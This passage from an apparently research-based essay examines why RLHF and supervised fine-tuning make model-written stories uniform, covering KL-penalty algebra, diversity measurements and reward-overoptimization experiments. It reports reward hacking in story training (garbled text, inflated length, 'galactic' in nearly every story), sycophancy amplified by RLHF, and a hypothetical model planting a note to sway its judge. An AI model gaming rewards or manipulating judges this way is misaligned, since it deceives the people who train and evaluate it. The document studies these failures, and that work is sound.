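Even at the optimum, if a thousand familiar stories have the same reward, they keep the proportions they had under the reference model, so the model wouldn't write the same story over and over. Training removes only the variety that affects the reward. Training with a reward model that scores familiar phrasing higher but scores all plots the same would make the phrasing uniform and leave the variety of plots unchanged.

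The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. If every score were doubled, β = 0.2 would produce the same model that β = 0.1 did before. The percentages above assume scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a developer who rescales the reward before training would get different percentages at the same β.

### Adding a preference for typical text

So far the reward could favor any kind of text. If raters also prefer typical text, as the researchers behind *Verbalized Sampling* estimated, the reference model's habits count twice. Their formula adds α log π_ref(y) to the reward for an answer's true utility. Substituting this into the optimum gives a probability proportional to

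π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β).

The exponent is 1 + α/β, where the 1 comes from the KL penalty and α/β comes from the raters' preference. Suppose a request has only three answers, all equally useful, and the reference model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of its output. With α = 0, training leaves those shares unchanged. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the most common answer rises from 50% to 66%. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and that answer rises to 95%. Because the answers are equally useful, all of this narrowing comes from typicality.

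The published estimate of 0.57 is a weight on the average log-probability per token. In a 300-token story, that equals a weight of 0.0019 on the total log-probability, which gives an exponent of 1.02 when β = 0.1. For a 20-token metaphor, the exponent would be about 1.29. Inserting 0.57 directly would give 6.7, but that treats the estimate as a weight on the total.

These corrected exponents aren't reliable estimates either. They assume that a developer's reward model has the same scale as a regression on helpfulness scores, which nobody has shown. The formula also uses π_ref for both the base models, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure typicality, and the reference model, which has usually been through SFT. If the two differ, the formula doesn't reduce to a single exponent, and training multiplies the reference model's probability by the base model's probability raised to the power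 α/β.

The algebra gives good reason to expect that a taste for typical text narrows a model's output, but it doesn't yet give the size of the effect. If raters do respond to the average per token, the effect should be larger for short pieces, such as metaphors, than for stories.

### Separating variety from the reference model

Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. both attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, even though removing the penalty would reduce variety further. In Xiao et al.'s example, 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, and a model trained without the penalty would always give that answer.

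The trouble is that the penalty does two jobs with one weight. KL is the difference between two quantities:

- Cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes texts that the reference model would rarely write.
- Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its output over many texts.

The KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model and also rewards it for variety. A developer who lowers the penalty's weight, β, to let the model improve on the reference model therefore lowers the reward for variety too.

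Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, drops the reference model from the objective and keeps only the entropy, with a weight of 1. They derived that, for the trained model to reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, the added term must be the negative logarithm of the model's own probability for the text, apart from some less relevant terms. At the optimum, each text y has a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. If there are only two texts and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the model writes that one 80% of the time. They also show that replacing KL with other standard measures of distance from the reference model (f-divergences) doesn't remove the bias.

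The method is hard to apply to language because nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible texts, and without a reference model only the reward counts against them. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a variant that applies the matching only among responses that resemble natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, it reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, though a good deal of the mismatch remains. The divergence measures how well the model follows the reward model, not whether readers would find the prose more varied or better.

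In the three-style example, perfect preference matching would produce 43% familiar prose and 29% of each other style. This is much more varied than 96.6% familiar prose. Familiar prose would still be the most common style, even though only 20% of raters put it first, because matching can reproduce the scores, but raters' first choices can't be inferred from them.

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, keeps the reference model but gives the two parts of KL separate weights. It maximizes

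average reward + w × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

(Slocum and colleagues call the entropy weight α, but here w avoids confusion with the weight on typicality.) The optimal probability of a text is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/w) × p^(1/w).

Standard RLHF is the case where w = β. At w = 1, the output matches the raters' shares, apart from the influence of the reference model. If β stays at 0.1 and w rises to 0.2, familiar prose falls from 96.6% to 79% of the output in the three-style example.

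The effect of Soft Preference Learning resembles raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of each next token, so a long text has many chances to go wrong. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole texts while keeping their order, so the texts the standard model was most likely to write are still the most likely.

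Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with requests for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model kept using the same doctor's name, the same gender and the same relative. Raising the ordinary temperature to 1.4 added variety but also many non-words. Soft Preference Learning with w at twice β added similar variety with much less damage. Still, the two stories they print from this method both have a seriously ill relative in a hospital, and one includes a barely coherent sentence about an estranged brother.

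In their larger test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety, giving nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine, and on six it did better than every sampling method they tried. The quality measures were a benchmark of mostly programming and business questions, the score of a separate reward model, and closeness to the reference model, none of which concerns prose. For creative writing, the evidence so far is a handful of printed examples and the statistics on 100 short stories about doctors.

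### When overweighting the majority helps

Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best between the standard setting and w = 1, because quality fell when w was too high. They suggest that noise in the data is one reason. Raters in the preference dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error.

Suppose one of two answers is clearly better, but careless raters pick the worse one 30% of the time. A model that matched their choices would also give the worse answer 30% of the time. Standard RLHF at β = 0.1 would cut this to about 0.02%. Narrowing is desirable in this case because it corrects the raters' mistakes, much as a majority vote would.

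The formula gives the same result for this crowd as for one in which 30% of raters sincerely prefer the other answer. Disagreement about style is more likely to reflect taste than disagreement about facts is, but a reward model gives each text a single score for both, and β applies to the whole score. A β low enough to remove careless mistakes will also remove spare and ornate prose. Some homogenized prose may therefore be a side effect of making models reliable.

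Slocum and colleagues found that Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school math problems when each model had 128 attempts, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. A more varied model also tends to do worse when it has only one attempt.

### Narrowing before preference training

The reference model, taken as given so far, may already be narrow. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety OLMo 3 lost at each stage of post-training. They had 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model each write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from math problems to stories. Their main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt.

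The study followed two lines of models that went through the same training stages with different data. The Think models, which reason step by step before they answer, were trained in SFT on about 2.3 million examples generated by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models, which answer directly, were trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

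| Change in semantic diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think, all tasks | Instruct, all tasks | Think, stories | Instruct, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% | −56% | −49% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% | −6% | −9% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −1% | −4% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% | 37% | 37% |

For stories, SFT removed far more variety than DPO in both lines. Fortier and colleagues likewise found that most of the similarity was present after SFT, but their study also used OLMo 3, so the results aren't independent.

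The table is a poor guide to how much each stage would narrow the output by itself. The Instruct models' SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, so their 38% loss is what remained after a second round of training on broader data had restored some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues also think DPO removed only 4% from the Think models because SFT had left little to remove. The two lines ended with nearly the same variety, though they lost it at different stages. If SFT and DPO would each narrow a model on their own, whichever comes first will look responsible. No model in the study had DPO without SFT, so we don't know how much DPO would remove from a base model.

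Six other models were trained with reinforcement learning directly, without SFT or DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average and about 100% on stories. But their rewards didn't measure creative writing, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. This suggests reinforcement learning doesn't narrow stories when the reward is unrelated to them, but it doesn't show what would happen with a reward for good stories.

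Karouzos and colleagues also report an effective number of modes, which is roughly how many completely different texts would be as varied as the 16 answers. On WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, this number fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both finished models. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The comparison with the base model is too lenient to establish that the stories got much better as variety fell. A base model has had no training in answering requests, and the trained models already won 93% and 97% of comparisons after SFT alone, so the test can't show whether DPO improved the stories further. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's scores as supplementary. Earlier tests of small judge models also give reason for caution, since some couldn't reliably tell a story from scrambled words.

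The stories also grew more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. A measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model. This study's measure of meaning therefore doesn't capture what people describe when they complain that all the stories use the same phrases.

Some of the variety lost in training is harmless to lose, because it came from wrong answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by removing mistakes from the variety lost among correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Stories have no answer key, so this method can't show how much of the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 came from removing incoherent stories.

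SFT doesn't have to narrow a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys and measured how often two answers to the same question matched. Before this training, answers from three of the four models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. With enough human examples, all four models came close to the human rate. On a dataset of human solutions to coding problems, some models started out too varied and others not varied enough, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

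Surveys and code are very different from stories, but the results fit the idea that SFT teaches a model to be about as varied as its examples. The Think models' examples came from only two teacher models, which had already had preference training, so some of the sameness that appears in SFT may still come from raters or judge models.

### The lighthouse keeper

A particular recurring character is harder to trace to a stage of training. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five plain requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's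 Secret".

The lighthouse keepers in the models' stories do not come from a large number of similar stories in the training data. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. It was also rare in the web text that OLMo 3 learned from. The closest match was the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data (for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), but even there "Elias" was only about a fiftieth as frequent as in the models' stories. Most of that fiction is quite different and includes a lot of fan fiction and adult content.

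Hamilton and Mimno then counted the post-training stories that contained any of the 11 words:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Overall, the words appeared in about 4% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain the pattern, and that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when developers combine them with powerful training methods. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

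Under the power law, a modest preference among raters could be enough to make these words common. Suppose that a reference model put one of them in 4% of its stories, in line with the post-training data, and that raters preferred those stories 63 to 37. At β = 0.1, training would raise the share to 88%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured whether raters prefer stories about lighthouse keepers, and we don't know how often OLMo's reference model wrote about them.

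The higher rate in the DPO data doesn't show that raters or judge models favored these stories, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the models that wrote the answers already tended to write about lighthouses, the rejected answers could contain just as many. Most of the SFT stories, by contrast, come from logs of real conversations, in which users often ask for particular characters or plots. A request for fan fiction about a cartoon is unlikely to produce a story about Elias, whereas "Write a story" lets the model choose everything. Stories about lighthouse keepers may be much more common among replies to such open requests than among the post-training stories as a whole, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't count those replies separately.

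## Testing for overoptimization in prose

In overoptimization, the reward score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. To detect this, researchers need a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. Uniform prose alone doesn't prove overoptimization, because training on even a perfect reward can narrow a model's prose.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because paying people to judge text at every stage of training is expensive, they replaced the raters with a "gold" model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its picks. They then trained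 language models to score highly on one of these proxies and recorded how the gold model scored their answers.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the model it started from, and R is the gain in gold score over that starting model. The researchers fitted the constants α and β to their results, and these are unrelated to the typicality weight α and KL weight β in the earlier formulas.

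The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens when log d = α/β − 1, and the score there is βd. The score falls back to zero when log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 (a KL of 7.4) and returns to zero when d is 7.4 (a KL of 55). Past that point, the trained model is worse than the one it started from, although its proxy score is still rising.

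Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so their peaks came later and were higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The formula for best-of-n is R(d) = d(α − βd), which they chose after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers and then used to predict the results for up to 60,000.

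*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as the true score. The formula fit the data with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

The curve also helps to distinguish overoptimization from narrowing. In the three-style example, a model that drops spare and ornate prose entirely moves by a KL of log 3, or about 1.1. Picking the best of seven drafts produces about the same KL, and the best-of-n experiment went as far as a KL of 10. So a model could lose most of its variety of style while the gold score is still rising. Whether it does depends on where the gold score peaks, which varies with the reward model, and on how many features narrow, since narrowing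 many at once takes more KL than narrowing one.

Gao and colleagues' experiment can detect only one of the two gaps that matter for prose, the one between the proxy and the raters' verdict. The gold model stands in for that verdict, so a falling gold score shows that the proxy has diverged from it. The researchers point out that raters may also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, which their setup can't capture. A model that faithfully copied poor average taste would therefore show no overoptimization in this experiment.

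### More data helps slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They derived that the best possible gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest that training may move the model. The logarithm appears because they treat training as a search for the best of many answers whose quality follows a normal curve. The best of m random draws from such a curve lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so each new answer adds less than the one before. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

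They tested this on general chat requests, including code and mathematics, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the peak score clearly grows slowly with M.

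If the maximum gain is exactly proportional to √log M, doubling a dataset of 300,000 comparisons raises it by less than 3%. A developer who doubles the data and sees little change in the prose has therefore learned little about whether the reward caused the homogenized prose.

### Four ways a measure can fail

To explain why the gold score falls, Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure:

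- Regressional: the reward is true quality plus random error, so the top-scoring text is partly good and partly lucky. Suppose a reward model happens to like stories set in Lisbon. Picking the best of a hundred stories will then favor Lisbon a little.
- Extremal: a pattern that holds for ordinary texts breaks down for extreme ones. A good simile can improve a paragraph, and a reward model may learn this from stories with two or three similes. The lesson no longer holds for a story with one in every sentence.
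- Causal: a feature goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Experienced writers may use more unusual words, but adding unusual words to a dull story won't make it better. The jargon that reward models favor in assistant answers may be a case of this.
- Adversarial: the trained model manipulates the measure. It might, for instance, add a note to the end of a story telling the judge model that critics loved it.

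Regressional failure alone can't make the gold score fall. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a story with a proxy score two points above average is on average one point better, so selecting for the proxy score still raises quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which training pushes the model towards texts unlike any that the proxy learned from. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and they warn that their curves may not hold for stronger models.

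For prose, regressional failure matters more than the curve suggests. A reward model's error is random in the sense that nobody intended it, but it recurs every time the model scores a story. If the model gives stories set in Lisbon too high a score, it will do so at every later training step. A language model trained on those scores could therefore set most of its stories in Lisbon without any of them being worse than before, and the gold score would not detect the repetition.

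### Training amplifies what the reward already favors

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a habit more common. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users who are wrong, but the proof applies to any feature that a text either has or lacks. In the notation of the earlier sections, where β is again the weight of the KL penalty, the optimal model changes the share of texts with the feature by

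p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m.

Here p is the share of the reference model's texts that have the feature. m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the texts with the feature, where r is a text's reward. m₀ is the same average over texts without the feature, and m is the average over all texts. The feature becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀, rarer if m₁ is smaller, and stays equally common if they are equal. Optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward but doesn't create one.

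Shapira and colleagues checked this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose on those questions as n increased and fell on the others.

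If this carries over to prose, a habit that spreads during preference training should get a higher reward than the alternatives before training starts. Researchers could take a few hundred metaphors about time from the reference model, score them with the reward model, and compare those that liken time to a river with the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the average reward gap between the two groups has the same sign as the raters' average preference. Real reward models don't meet those conditions, so a higher score for the river metaphors could come from the raters' taste or from the reward model's error.

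The proof also concerns the optimum. In real training, a language model learns from its own samples, so if several themes earn the same reward, it could drift towards whichever became common first. Some shared quirks may be accidents of this kind.

Good writing can also become less common under optimization even when its average reward is higher. Suppose that half of a reference model's stories contain clichés. Every story without clichés scores 1 point. Of the stories with clichés, 99% score 0 and 1% score 8, because the reward model badly overrates a few of them. Clichéd stories have a much lower average reward (0.08 against 1), and at β = 10, when optimization is very weak, their share falls slightly, to 48%. At β = 1 it rises to 92%, because e^(r/β) gives so much weight to the few stories that score 8. Shapira and colleagues warn that the same can happen with sycophancy, where a few extreme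 scores can reverse the direction that the averages predict if optimization is strong.

A KL penalty doesn't protect against such errors if they are large enough, because the penalty for writing a rare text grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose the reference model would write a certain kind of nonsense once in a million texts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points when ordinary texts get about 0. A model that writes this nonsense 1% of the time has a KL of only 0.08, so at β = 1 it loses 0.08 points to the penalty and gains 10 in reward. If errors followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of one point, a one-in-a-million text would score less than 5 points, and writing it 1% of the time would gain less than the penalty takes away. Errors are heavy-tailed when huge ones are much more common than a normal curve allows. With heavy tails, there is always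 some rarer text with a much higher score, so a model can in theory raise its average reward without limit while its KL stays close to zero, and its writing may not improve at all. Raising β doesn't prevent this. The scores of a real reward model do have limits, so in practice the risk depends on how wrong its scores are for the strangest texts.

### Stories judged by models of Reddit voters

Two experiments from 2026 looked for overoptimization in fiction. Both used LitBench, a collection of paired stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompt. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the preferred one.

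Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) followed Gao and colleagues' design in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on 21,000 of these pairs, agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They used its choices to train two kinds of judge models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges gave a verdict immediately, while thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first.

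The researchers then used the judges to train language models by online DPO. For each prompt, the language model wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and DPO trained the language model to favor that story over the other. The judges therefore had to compare stories quite unlike the human ones they had been trained on. Every ten steps, the researchers saved the language model's stories and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. They calculated one set of ratings from the judge's choices and another from the gold model's.

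One run with a thinking judge shows clear signs of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the language model's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The judge would therefore pick a story from step 460 over one from step 320 about 72% of the time, but the gold model would only about 15% of the time.

Most runs had smaller declines. Across eight matched settings, language models ended an average of 60 points below their peak when trained by answer-only judges and 130 points below when trained by thinking judges. Some of the best runs peaked in the last few dozen steps, so they may have been too short to show a decline. Larger language models did better overall, but with thinking judges the largest one peaked earliest, at about step 130. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model peaked at almost the same distance as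 a smaller one, so it's unclear whether size makes overoptimization worse.

Thinking judges predicted the gold model's choices between human stories more accurately than answer-only judges at every size. But training against answer-only judges gave the language model a higher peak gold score in seven of the eight settings. A partly trained thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced better results than a later version with 82.3%. A reward model's accuracy on existing stories is a poor guide to what happens when a language model is trained against that reward model.

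The most relevant result for homogenized prose comes from Raychev and colleagues, who checked stories from two settings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the language model trained with an answer-only judge had the same opening line. Stories from the model trained with a thinking judge had fewer duplicate lines, but the researchers report that style converged with both judges.

These stories came from the snapshot with the highest gold rating, so the prose had become extremely uniform before the gold score fell. If we accept the gold model as the standard, overoptimization can't explain the sameness. The prose could have narrowed under a reward that matches the gold model's ratings. The sameness could also come from an error that the gold model shares with the judges, since they are all Qwen3 models and the judges were trained on the gold model's choices.

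Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL weight β from 0.1 down to 0.002. As β fell, the best gold rating rose from about 360 to about 1,120, though not perfectly steadily. The power law predicts that lower values of β narrow the prose more, so a developer who tuned β by such a score would have chosen the setting predicted to narrow it most.

### A catalog of exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 12,414 story prompts for 200 steps, using LitBench's 8-billion-parameter reward model to provide the reward. They measured quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public benchmark in which a judge model (GLM 5.2) scores 96 stories on 22 criteria. They call it reward hacking when the reward score rises and the benchmark score falls.

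The experiment compared ordinary training with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 read 32 of the model's latest stories, along with their reward scores, and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could then add one penalty to a list. A smaller judge model checked every new story against the list, and each match lowered the story's reward by half a point.

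| Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Average reward score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

GLM 5.2 found 15 such habits in the stories. Some examples, in the order in which it added them:

| Step | Habit | What the stories did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted each other or said the same thing twice |
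| 15 | Garbled text | Stray foreign characters and broken words appeared in the middle of sentences |
| 25 | Inflated length | Stories ran well past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues |
| 40 | Cosmic stakes | A sheep turned out to be preventing the destruction of a continent |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogues | Several paragraphs repeated the theme after the story had ended |
| 95 | Instant conversion | A villain or skeptic gave in after one short speech |
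| 135 | Hidden heroism | A character's terrible act turned out to have saved many lives |

Without penalties, almost every story at the end of training contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the reasoning the model wrote before each story, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

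This looks more like a Goodhart failure than 94% of stories sharing one opening line does, because the benchmark score had already fallen when the researchers counted "galactic". But the list of habits includes both garbled text, which nobody wants and the reward model was surely wrong to encourage, and sentimental epilogues and heroic twists, which Reddit voters might like. GLM 5.2 had instructions to look for flaws that make a story worse for its reader, but no readers confirmed its findings.

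The size of the fall is also uncertain. The best score is the highest of a series of noisy measurements, so later scores would tend to be lower even if the stories stayed equally good. For ordinary training, the average over the last 50 steps was 56.0, about three points below the peak. That is a small drop on a scale of 100, and it was measured in a single run by a single judge.

The improvement from the penalties is harder to interpret, because GLM 5.2 both wrote them and judged the final stories. The penalties may have trained the language model to suit GLM 5.2's taste. Baldo and colleagues did not check for this in the stories, but they did in their other experiment, on an AI counselor's replies to patients, where two more models rated the same conversations. By all three judges' ratings, quality fell without penalties and the penalties helped.

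The counseling experiment also tested two possible remedies. The first showed the reward model whole conversations, so that it could detect a reply that started like the last one. The second retrained it on about 15,000 new pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the habits on the list. In both cases, quality still rose and then fell, and most of the exploits that appeared after retraining were different from the earlier ones. The experiment tried only one round of retraining. The new pairs came from the old reward model's scores and the list of penalties, so the clinical psychologists who supplied the original judgments were not involved in creating them.

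Gao and colleagues' formula gives a more optimistic prediction for repeated rounds. If developers divide a training run into k equal parts and collect fresh choices for each, the final gold score should rise by βd log k, with β and d as in their curve. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

### What fresh raters could settle

In all of these overoptimization experiments, the "true" score came from another model. If this gold model shares the proxy's mistakes, it will keep giving high scores to prose that people have stopped liking, and the decline will look smaller or later than it is. If it misjudges unusual texts, its scores may fall even though people still like the prose. Raychev and colleagues had a different judge model compare 80 pairs of stories by language models trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the answer-only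 side 42 times, so it didn't confirm the gold model's preference.

The more decisive test is to have new raters from the original pool compare answers from versions of a language model trained with increasing strength. Each version would answer the same prompts, and the raters would not know which version wrote which answer. As training strength increases, the raters' preference for the trained versions should rise and then fall if the model has overoptimized a proxy, or rise and level off if its prose is a faithful average of rater taste.

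Neither of the story experiments included this test, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that lay readers slightly preferred AI excerpts to those by MFA writers, but this is only indirect evidence. The readers compared finished models with human writers, so their choices can't show whether a less heavily trained version of the same model would have done better.

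The number of judgments required is a serious obstacle, because the expected differences are small even without overoptimization. In the three-style example, a model that writes only familiar prose would win about 57% of comparisons with the reference model, because it wins 60% of the time when the reference model writes in another style and half the time when both use the familiar one. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, researchers would need about 440 independent judgments to distinguish 57% from 50%. To detect a later fall from 57% to 53%, they would need about 2,400 judgments of each version. Comparing the most heavily trained version directly with a middle one would take fewer judgments, since an overoptimized model should win less than half of those comparisons.

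The choice of raters matters as much as their number. In both story experiments, the original raters were Reddit users who voted on stories, often after seeing how others had voted. If crowd workers disliked the galactic stories, the reward model might have mispredicted the voters' preferences, or the voters might like space operas more than crowd workers do. The test would need readers from the same forum who judge the stories without seeing any votes.

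## Judging one piece at a time and reading many

Fresh raters could still miss a cause of homogenized prose, because each would judge one pair of stories at a time. A story about a lighthouse keeper is repetitive only alongside others like it, which the usual rating task doesn't show. A reward model could therefore learn raters' sincere choices perfectly, and the same people could still dislike the language model's prose after reading a lot of it.

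This third explanation for why model prose sounds alike doesn't require anyone to have misjudged an individual piece. Readers can notice the sameness by reading more from the same model, without the training or reflection that considered judgment requires.

### Ten readings

Suppose that a familiar story is worth 1.0 to a reader the first time and loses 10% of its value with each repetition, while a varied story is worth 0.9 every time. A rater who compares one of each always picks the familiar story. But ten familiar stories are worth about 6.5 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and ten varied ones are worth 9.0. The familiar stories have the higher total through the third reading (2.71 against 2.70) and the lower total from the fourth on.

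Preference training makes the problem worse. If the first-reading values are Bradley-Terry scores, 52.5% of raters choose the familiar story. If half of the reference model's stories are familiar, the optimal model at β = 0.1 writes familiar stories 73% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.95 to 0.97, but the expected value of ten readings falls from 8.5 to 7.7.

More comparisons between single pieces can't correct for repetition, because the reward gives a story the same score however often the model writes it. The average reward weights each text's score by its share of the output, so the model maximizes the average by always writing the top-scoring text. The KL penalty does depend on how the model spreads its output, but it measures distance from the reference model and doesn't use raters' judgments.

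A rater's previous reading is hidden context, in Siththaranjan and colleagues' sense. A reader who had just finished nine familiar stories would value a tenth familiar story at 0.39 and pick the varied story instead. Jiang and colleagues collected a large set of ratings, but only of single answers and pairs.

A little familiarity is better than complete variety in this example. Ten readings are worth the most, about 9.06, when around 12% of the model's stories are familiar, because readers still enjoy an occasional familiar one.

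The 10% loss is an assumption, and repetition can have the opposite effect, since people often like things more after encountering them a few times (the mere exposure effect). But over ten readings, the varied stories still come out ahead if the familiar story loses more than about 2.4% of its value with each repetition. Experiments would need to test whether real readers lose interest that quickly.

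### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this difference between a piece and a collection. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people each read and rated six stories, one at a time, without knowing who had received ideas.

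Raters scored stories by people with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable the story was. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Raters also found the five-idea stories better written, more enjoyable and less boring. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a test of verbal creativity, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

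The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Similarity was about 90 for people who wrote alone. Access to one AI idea raised it by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among the unaided stories. Later papers sometimes report these percentages as the rise in similarity itself, which overstates the effect about tenfold.

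The raters judged how novel, original and rare each story was, and they gave higher scores to stories from the more uniform groups. Each rater read six stories from a random mixture of the three groups, so no rater could notice that one group had converged. Asking raters to reward originality therefore doesn't prevent homogenization if they see too little of the output to know what is original.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI's ideas but the stories as a whole become less varied. They didn't test whether readers would enjoy the more uniform collection less. The writers wrote their own sentences, and embeddings mostly track meaning, so the experiment is better evidence about convergence in plots than in prose.

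### Replications and challenges

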